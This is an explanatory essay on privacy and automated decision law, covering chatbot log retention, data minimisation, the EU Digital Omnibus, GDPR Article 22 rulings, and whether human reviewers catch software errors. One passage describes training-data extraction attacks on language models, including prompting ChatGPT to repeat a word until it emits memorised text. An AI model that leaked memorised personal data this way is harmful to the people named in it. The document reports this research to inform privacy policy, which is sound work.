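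OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. Wang refused to let a ChatGPT user intervene in the case. On 9 October she approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI resumed its normal deletions but had to keep the logs it had already preserved and those from accounts the newspaper had flagged.

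In a separate order that November, Wang told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so they came from records OpenAI kept anyway. Lawyers and experts would see them under a confidentiality order. That is much safer than what AOL did, but people tell chatbots things that can identify them even without a name.

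A court can therefore suspend a retention limit, and only data that nobody stored are entirely out of its reach. The order was not necessarily wrong, because courts need evidence and deletion can protect a company as well as its users. If the chatbot had given the mother in Dublin bad advice and she had missed her deadline to appeal, she might need the log herself.

### Why general-purpose models strain the rules

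A purpose as broad as "training AI" hardly limits data collection. A general-purpose model is meant to answer questions about anything, so its developer can describe almost any text as relevant. A speech recogniser for Māori, by contrast, has a definite purpose, and its makers can tell whether a given recording helps.

Models can also store parts of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 that the model might have memorised. They confirmed that 604 appeared word for word in the training data. One contained a person's name, email address, phone number and street address, all from a single document. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which eventually made it produce other text instead. They recovered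 more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 of queries.

Developers can reduce memorisation, as the Apertus team did by leaving some tokens out of the training objective. But a model can still output a fact about someone without reproducing any passage, and it may then be impossible to tell which documents the fact came from. This complicates requests for erasure. The only certain way to remove the influence of a person's data is to retrain the model without it.

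Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper version. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To forget one person whose data are in a single part, the developer retrains only the model for that part. With 20 parts, one request means retraining 5% of the system. If 50 requests arrive together and fall at random, the expected share is:

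1 − (19/20)^50 ≈ 92%

So the saving disappears for a service that receives thousands of requests, unless it can predict who will ask. Small models each trained on a twentieth of the data also perform worse than one trained on all of it, which makes the method unattractive for language models.

Other researchers adjust a finished model so that it stops giving the unwanted answers, but this often hides the knowledge without destroying it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that had supposedly forgotten certain texts. With methods designed to preserve general ability, the models still retained 21% of the target knowledge on average. Rounding the parameters to four bits each, which people routinely do to fit a model on cheaper hardware, raised the figure to 83%.

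### Whether less data means more privacy

Minimisation is much easier when a model makes only one kind of prediction. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) tested recommender systems using only part of each user's history. Average recommendation quality often fell very little, but some users lost much more than others, which an average can hide.

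*Data Minimization at Inference Time* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) examines what a person must disclose to a trained model. It presents a method that requests one item at a time and stops when further answers would not change the prediction. On some tasks, people could disclose as little as 10% of their information without losing accuracy. A benefits office could use the same idea to stop asking questions once a claim was clearly valid, though it would still need a model trained on people's full records.

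How much training data is "necessary" depends on how much improvement justifies collecting more. Suppose a system trained on a million people's records makes errors in 20% of cases, and each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by a tenth. Adding a second million people lowers it by 2 percentage points, to 18%. Going from 4 million to 8 million lowers it by only 1.6 points and requires 4 million more people's records. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating this curve during collection and stopping when the expected gain falls below a minimum. The method is sensible, but somebody has to choose the minimum, and a developer competing to build the best model will choose a very low one.

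Using less data also doesn't guarantee privacy. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tested several algorithms that remove information a model does not need, then attacked what remained. The amount of data removed did not match the amount of privacy gained. An attacker can often infer a missing detail from those that remain, such as income from a postcode and a job title. A smaller training set can also increase the risk for the people left in it, because a model trained on few examples tends to memorise them.

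Removing duplicate text from training data is one of the best ways to reduce how much memorised text a model reproduces. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. Models trained without the duplicates reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often and were at least as accurate with less training.

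Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The developer adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out any one record barely changes the result. In the basic version, for any possible outcome:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

A smaller ε means more privacy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2 and a tiny allowance for failure. Google said it was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covered single passages of 1,024 tokens, so it was weaker for a person whose details appeared in many passages. Differential privacy works better with more data, because the noise averages out, so developers who adopt it have a reason to collect more. Minimisation therefore protects best against breaches, court orders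 and new uses of stored records, and is much less effective at stopping a trained model from revealing what it learned.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, including the rules on automated decisions. Its new Article 88c would have confirmed that a company may use personal data for the "development and operation of an AI system" on the ground of legitimate interest, unless another law required consent (Taylor Wessing, *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal*, 2025).

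Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. A company that relies on it does not have to ask permission, but must show that it has a legitimate aim, that it needs the data to achieve that aim and that people's rights do not outweigh the aim. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) explains that the Commission offered people more transparency and an unconditional right to object in return for making this ground clearer. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists data minimisation among the safeguards that companies would still have to demonstrate.

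The national governments, negotiating as the Council of the EU, first rejected the clause and then revived it. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed it. A May draft moved what was left into a recital, an explanatory passage with less legal force. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the Irish presidency's draft of 2 October again let companies train AI without consent on the basis of legitimate interest. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, with the clause now numbered 88bis.

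According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's text keeps the balancing of interests and would apply safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR to all AI processing, whichever legal ground a company used. Training data could contain sensitive data, such as health records, only as incidental residue. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, where that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. With this fallback, the Council in effect concedes that unlearning does not work reliably. A company that bought pseudonymised data and could not identify the people in them could treat the data as non-personal.

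The sharpest criticism has come from noyb, a Vienna privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the position "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would now generally override people's rights. The clause would cover people who were never customers, and messages they typed decades ago. The group also says that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to all processing, so repeating them adds nothing.

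A company would still have to pass the balancing test, so the claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful goes too far. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes a more careful objection in *The Digital Omnibus*, which warns that naming AI in the law risks "creating a presumption that large-scale data reuse is acceptable". A judge could well read the law that way in a close case.

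EAIF (2026), which represents AI businesses, supports the change, arguing that doubt about the legal ground has led European companies to train models outside the EU, without any benefit to the people whose data they use. Ströbele Romero reports that Aura Salla, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file, told a conference that Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it allowed them to use data.

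Yet several specialists think the clause would change very little. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the EU's data protection authorities called it unnecessary because they had already confirmed in 2024 that developers could rely on legitimate interest. Beck's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises an article by the lawyers Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, who conclude that the proposal essentially confirms existing law and doesn't solve companies' main problems.

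Compared with the Commission's version, people would lose most on the right to object. The Commission would have let the mother in Dublin refuse without giving a reason. Under Article 21 she must object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling reasons. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports the Commission's reform and describes the original proposal as a bargain in which developers got a clearer legal basis and people got an unconditional right to object. The May draft removed both, and in October the Council restored only the legal basis. A fairer compromise would also restore the unconditional right, though it comes too late once training has finished and is little use to someone who doesn't know a company has their data.

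None of this formally repeals Article 5. The Council of the EU's February *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) says in an explanatory passage that companies relying on legitimate interest must still comply with all the GDPR's other principles. But the same draft would treat later use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, even if the research also served a commercial interest. The May draft tightened this by requiring research to be independent and its results verifiable. Without such conditions, a company could describe almost any training run as research and avoid the question of whether it had collected its users' old conversations for that purpose.

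The package would also affect what the public learns about breaches. Companies currently must report a breach to the regulator unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. According to KIberblick, the Council's position would require them to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

The Council's position is not law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, whereas noyb lists Germany among the supporters. The German government had pressed for looser rules in several areas, including an exemption for "low-risk" organisations. Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia had argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real personal data.

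By early December 2026 the European Parliament had not adopted a position. Members presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). Salla and her co-negotiator, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, have since had to work through more than 1,500 amendments. Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, and the two disagree about the purpose of the reform. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the Council.

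### Misuse, discrimination and small developers

Developers need logs to spot misuse and ban the accounts responsible. A criminal who spreads an attack over several months may look harmless in any 30-day period, and investigators may learn what to look for only after the relevant conversations have been deleted.

A company can keep suspicious conversations for longer without keeping everyone's. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to retain flagged conversations for up to two years. Suppose the service with a million conversations a day flags one in a thousand, keeps those for two years and deletes the rest after 30 days. It holds about:

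30,000,000 + (1,000 × 730) ≈ 30.7 million

Keeping everything for two years would require storing 730 million conversations, so the selective rule reduces the archive by about 96%. But the rule depends on the filter, which can make mistakes. A conversation it misses is deleted after a month, and an innocent person's question that looks alarming is kept for two years. People flagged by mistake should at least be able to find out and contest the flag. To detect slow campaigns, a company can keep summaries of patterns across many accounts, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio, which groups conversations by topic and leaves out identifying details. With these summaries, a company can notice a new kind of fraud but usually can't prove who committed it.

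Organisations often lack the data they need to test their software for discrimination. A benefits office that does not record ethnicity cannot tell whether its software wrongly stops payments to one ethnic group more often than another. The software can still discriminate without this data, because a postcode or a surname can indicate ethnicity.

EU law already allows such tests. According to Barczentewicz, a companion package extended an exception in the AI Act so that organisations using AI, as well as those building it, may process sensitive data to detect bias when strictly necessary. The data protection authorities had insisted on strict necessity, according to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* reports that Kaljurand opposed the extension, arguing that it implied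 AI needed fewer safeguards than other processing.

Her worry is reasonable, but a test can use a sample rather than a permanent register of everyone's ethnicity. If the software wrongly stops 10% of payments in a group, a random sample of 1,000 people from that group gives the rate to within about:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The office could ask those people their ethnicity, run the comparison and delete the answers. For a very small minority, the sample might have to include nearly everyone, and people with reason to distrust the state might refuse to answer.

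Strict rules may also favour companies that are already large, which can afford lawyers to defend their choice of legal ground, while a start-up may give up on the data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the GDPR took effect. The average site temporarily cut its use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, mostly dropping small ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%.

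noyb draws the opposite conclusion about the Omnibus. It argues that looser rules would mainly help Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have collected data for decades, because most European companies have neither the data nor the money to compete. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different rules. Complicated paperwork is hardest on small firms, whereas permission to reuse old data is worth most to whoever has the largest archive. The Council wants the Commission to report on whether the duties are proportionate for smaller businesses, Rudl notes. Simpler paperwork for them, combined with deletion dates that also apply to data collected years ago, would address both problems. It would not take away the advantage that large companies have already built into their models.

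## Individual rights against automated decisions

Strict data rules limit what an organisation can know about someone, but they do little for a person its software has already turned down. She needs to find out what happened and get a wrong decision changed. Laws on automated decisions usually give her some combination of five rights: to be told that software was involved, to get an explanation, to correct the data, to have a human review the decision, and not to be subject to an automated decision at all.

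### Five rights and one refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments

The bank accepts anyone who scores at least 560. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment scores:

500 + (2 × 40) − (40 × 1) = 540

The software refuses her within seconds. Which right helps her depends on what went wrong.

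| Right | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Not knowing that software made the decision | The decision itself |
| To get an explanation | Not knowing which facts counted against her | A bad rule that the bank explains accurately |
| To correct data | A payment wrongly recorded as missed | A bad formula applied to accurate data |
| To have a human review the decision | A refusal that ignores unusual circumstances | The same mistake in cases nobody appeals |
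| Not to be subject to the decision | A refusal by software alone | An official's own errors or prejudice |

If she paid on time and her creditor recorded the payment wrongly, correcting the record is enough. Her score rises to 580, and the bank should accept her once it runs the formula again. The childminder who lost her Child Benefit over a flight she never booked needed the same remedy.

Such errors are fairly common in credit files. For a 2012 report to Congress, the FTC had 1,001 people check their credit reports with expert help. Of these, 26% identified at least one potentially material error. After they disputed the errors, 13% saw their credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper loan.

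If the applicant did miss the payment, but only because she was in hospital, there is no error to correct. A reviewer could take the hospital stay into account, which the formula cannot. If the formula gives missed payments too much weight, a reviewer might still approve her loan, but the next applicant would face the same formula. If she insisted on a human decision from the start, she would get a loan officer, who might apply the same criteria more slowly.

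### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It is attractive because a bank can give one without publishing its model, and the applicant needs no knowledge of statistics to understand it.

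She is 20 points short. Each extra thousand of income adds 2 points, so with one missed payment she would have needed:

40 + (20 ÷ 2) = 50, an income of 50,000

With no missed payments, her existing income would have been more than enough:

500 + (2 × 40) = 580

So the bank can truthfully tell her either "you would have got the loan with an income of 50,000" or "you would have got the loan with no missed payments". Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that alters the result, but comparing a change in income with a change in missed payments requires a common scale. They divide each change by how much that item typically varies between people. If applicants' incomes typically vary by 20,000 and their missed payments by one, the two changes measure:

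10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 for income, and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for missed payments

Software that reported only the smaller change would show only that she needed to earn more, and would omit the missed payment, the one fact she might be able to prove wrong. A useful explanation should therefore give several counterfactuals, including one for each fact that counted against her.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) points out that a change in the data may not match anything a person can do. The applicant might earn 50,000 by changing jobs, but many lenders also count how long someone has been with an employer, so her score could fall. The bank might also have changed its formula by the time she reapplies.

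A counterfactual explanation also does not justify the rule behind the decision. If the bank took off 400 points for a missed payment instead of 40, it could explain the refusal just as accurately. The applicant would learn that one late payment had ruined her chances, but she would need another ground, such as discrimination law, to challenge the formula.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has four paragraphs.

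Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting whether she will repay a loan. Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, but a film recommendation would hardly ever qualify.

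Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot escape the rule by having an employee sign off whatever the software produces. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But if a loan officer weighs the software's score against other evidence, Article 22 does not apply, even if the score strongly influenced her.

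The second paragraph allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. A lender will usually rely on the contract exception or on consent, while a benefits office will usually need a law.

Under the third paragraph, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. These requirements do not apply when a law authorises the decision, because that law must contain its own safeguards. A benefit claimant's protection may therefore depend on how well her national parliament drafted the statute.

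The fourth paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. To use such data, an organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law, as well as suitable safeguards. If the applicant told the bank about her hospital stay, the bank could not add a health score to its formula without meeting these conditions.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations, but one of the regulation's recitals refers to a right to an explanation of the decision reached, and Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that people could claim only a general description of the system. Selbst and Powles countered in *Meaningful Information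 and the Right to Explanation*, published the same year, that the information had to be useful enough for people to exercise their rights. The EU's Court of Justice settled most of this dispute in 2025, after an earlier ruling on who makes the decision when a credit score is used.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to banks and shops. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known in the court papers as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for their data and an explanation of how it had been used. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each item as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

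In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The judges reasoned that without this reading there would be a gap in protection, because the agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it to the applicant, and the bank would not have the information to do so.

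The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must have a valid exception before it automates the decision, even if nobody objects. This burdens individuals less than a right they would have to invoke.

If the bank in the example had bought its scores from an agency and rejected everyone below 560, the applicant could demand the logic behind the score from the agency. If loan officers instead approved a third of the people below the cut-off after reading their files, the agency would have a good argument that its score was only advice. The same score may therefore be a decision at one bank and advice at another, so an agency with many customers can either find out how each bank uses its scores or assume that Article 22 applies to all of them.

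### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

The later case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, but the parties disagreed about how much it had to disclose.

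In February 2025 the Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that an agency could satisfy the duty by showing how far a change in the person's data would have changed the outcome, which is a counterfactual explanation.

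The bank should therefore tell the refused applicant that her recorded missed payment was decisive, and roughly how much higher her income would have had to be. A letter saying that it "considers income and payment history" is not enough. The bank's formula is simple enough to print in full, but a lender using a model with thousands of parameters would need a clearer way to describe it.

Even a short explanation can reveal part of a trade secret. Suppose the bank says that an applicant needs an income of 50,000 with one missed payment, but only 30,000 with none:

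500 + (2 × 50) − 40 = 560, and 500 + (2 × 30) = 560

Anyone who compares the two answers can work out that a missed payment counts for as much as 20,000 of income. A rival lender could collect many such answers and reconstruct much of the formula.

The Court held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected and decides how much that person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This seems fair, though a regulator with many disputed models would need staff who could understand them. Companies can also avoid the conflict by using simpler scores. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on 12 criteria that consumers would be able to follow for themselves.

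### The proposal to change Article 22

The Digital Omnibus, which would also ease AI training on personal data, could make these decisions easier to automate. A lender that relies on the contract exception must now show that automation is "necessary". On a strict reading it rarely is, because a loan officer could read the application instead. The European Commission proposed applying the exception even if a human could have made the decision. It also proposed replacing the GDPR's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed.

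The governments' position on Article 22 has moved back and forth. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed an early Council compromise for deleting the change to the article, but by May the change was back. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, appears to restore the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its recital keeps the Commission's main point, that a company may automate a decision a human could take. It adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one.

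It is unconfirmed whether the governments' October position leaves Article 22 intact, and the June draft is a reason to doubt that it does. Either way, the existing article remains in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a new one.

The change would affect the bank more than the refused applicant. She would still have the right to human intervention and to contest the refusal, but the bank would no longer need to justify automating the decision. Supporters can reasonably argue that few people want to wait a week for an official to approve a small loan. But applicants' protection would depend much more on the quality of the appeal.

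The Council of the EU's May draft of the Omnibus would let organisations refuse access requests, which people use to get explanations, if they could demonstrate "abusive intention". One of its examples, demanding compensation after provoking a refusal, is reasonable. Another is making a request intended to adversely affect a court case, which a bank might try to use against an applicant who was gathering evidence to sue it. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory, or because the person wants to check whether the processing was lawful.

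### The applicant in the EU

In the EU, the bank must tell the applicant about automated decision-making when it collects her data. After the refusal, she can ask for the logic behind the decision, have the record of the missed payment corrected and demand a human review. The bank normally has one month to answer a request for access or correction, and can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses her request, she can complain to the data protection authority for free or go to court, where she can also seek compensation for any damage.

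A newer consumer credit law, Directive 2023/2225, gives her a more direct route. National rules under it had to apply from 20 November 2026. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer if it used automated processing and explain how to contest the result. The consumer can then obtain a clear explanation, give her own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so the bank cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the result.

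Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, and applies even when a human made the final decision. To claim an explanation, a person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

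The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate package of changes to the AI Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The Council gave the package final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so people will have little practical use for it before the end of 2027.

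Even then it might not help this applicant. If the bank's staff chose the numbers 2 and 40 by hand, the formula is probably not an AI system under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The GDPR applies either way, because its rules on automated decisions cover even simple software. For the same reason, most of its protection would cover the simple database match that led to families losing their Child Benefit, if no official had been meaningfully involved.

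### The applicant in the UK

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed many more automated decisions.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far profiling contributed to it. Article 22B keeps strict limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data. It also forbids solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime. Other significant decisions no longer need to fall under the exceptions for contract, law or consent.

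Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister use regulations to specify what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and to add to the safeguards. Parliament has to approve these regulations, but ministers can still change which decisions the rules cover without a new Act.

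The bank in the example uses income and payment history, neither of which is sensitive data, so it can automate the refusal without showing that automation was necessary. The applicant can still demand a review, correct her file and request meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. She can also ask a credit agency to attach a note of up to 200 words to a disputed entry. British judges may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but don't have to follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both after Brexit took effect.

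The reform therefore weakens the right not to be subject to automated decisions but keeps the other four. This is probably tolerable for a small loan. It is more worrying when a person cannot apply elsewhere while waiting for the review, as with a benefits office.

### The applicant in Colorado

Two federal laws give the applicant an explanation and a way to correct errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally requires a lender to notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her how to get them, and "your score was too low" is not a sufficient reason. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that based its refusal on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. She can dispute an entry in the report, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. Neither law gives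 her the right to have a person reconsider the decision.

Colorado's SB 26-189 will add to these rights from 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which focused much more on preventing discrimination through risk management and impact assessments. The new law covers software that materially influences important decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. Organisations must disclose that they use such software and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain its role in plain language. People can correct inaccurate data and ask for meaningful human review, but only as far as review is commercially reasonable.

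That condition gives the bank an argument against a careful review when the loan is small and the review would cost more than the profit. The applicant also cannot sue under the new law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. However, Colorado covers software that influences a human decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made solely by software. An American lender could therefore owe her a review where a European one could argue that Article 22 did not apply.

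California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give notice beforehand, explain the logic on request and often let people opt out. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

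California's rules on automated decisions apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is one of the clearest legal definitions of meaningful human review. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules will often protect a job applicant more than someone seeking a bank loan.

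### Do reviewers catch the errors?

All these laws assume that a human can recognise when the software is wrong. Experiments give only partial support for that.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

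Explaining the model to the reviewer does not necessarily help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran several experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A loan officer who understands a lending formula might likewise check the arithmetic and overlook a missing fact.

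Other studies are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a tool to show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were handling real calls and could compare the score with what they learned from the call and from official records. But the study was not a randomised experiment, and the workers had no reason to think of themselves as merely checking a machine.

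*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, that tested whether people trust algorithms too much. Participants received the same kind of advice, presented as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not defer more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, however, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whichever source it was attributed to. The third experiment, on civil servants, did not find this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

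*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the humans were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

These experiments are evidence against having a person glance at every output, but weaker evidence against appeals. Most of them gave reviewers roughly the same information as the software, whereas someone who appeals can supply new evidence, such as a hospital letter or a bank statement that proves she paid on time. Review is most valuable when the reviewer has evidence the software lacked.

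### Who has to complain

Critics also object that individual rights leave the work of finding errors to the people with the least time and information. A loan applicant must notice the refusal, suspect a mistake, understand the explanation and gather evidence. Someone who needs the money for rent may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate instead.

American health insurance shows how few people appeal even when their chances are good. KFF, a health research organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for treatment approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers overturned 81.7% of those at least in part:

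3,200,000 × 0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 306,000

About 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. Not all of them involved software, and people probably appealed the cases they were most likely to win, so the success rate for the rest would have been lower. Even at a much lower rate, many patients would have missed out on care they were entitled to.

Low take-up and weak review compound each other. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of those people appeal and reviewers correct half the mistakes they see, the process repairs:

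1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 25

The other 975 people still have no loan, even though the bank offers a right of appeal. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse, because people are often unable to do the oversight expected of them and their presence makes a faulty system look acceptable. The agency can then blame the reviewer for errors that the software's designers should have prevented. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show in advance that the proposed oversight works.

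That is a strong objection to relying on review alone, but abolishing individual rights would remove one way of finding faults. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract produced a rule that now binds credit agencies across the EU. An appeal can also reveal a problem that the designers never thought to test for, but the organisation wastes that information if it corrects one file without changing the formula.

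Group claims can help many people when one fault is discovered. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and lets member states allow such organisations to act without being asked. An EU directive on representative actions also requires every member state to let approved bodies sue on behalf of groups of consumers. If a software fault caused a credit agency to record thousands of payments as missed, a consumer association could prove the fault once for everyone in the group.

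In Britain, procedure can easily defeat a group claim. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a data protection case, potentially worth £3 billion, on behalf of about four million iPhone users, largely because the claimant had not tried to prove what damage each person suffered. The ruling protects companies from paying people who lost nothing, but it also makes many small losses too expensive to litigate. Group claims work less well when each refusal has a different cause, and campaigners may prefer cases that attract publicity.

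The bank could also improve the review process. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, such as asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Reviews would take longer with this method, so the bank would have to give its staff enough time for them.

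The bank would also need to know whether its reviewers catch errors. If they overturn only 2% of refusals, the formula may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving whatever it decides. To find out, the bank can add 100 files with known errors to their normal work. If they correct 80 of them, the low figure is reassuring, but if they correct only ten, the review does little to catch mistakes.

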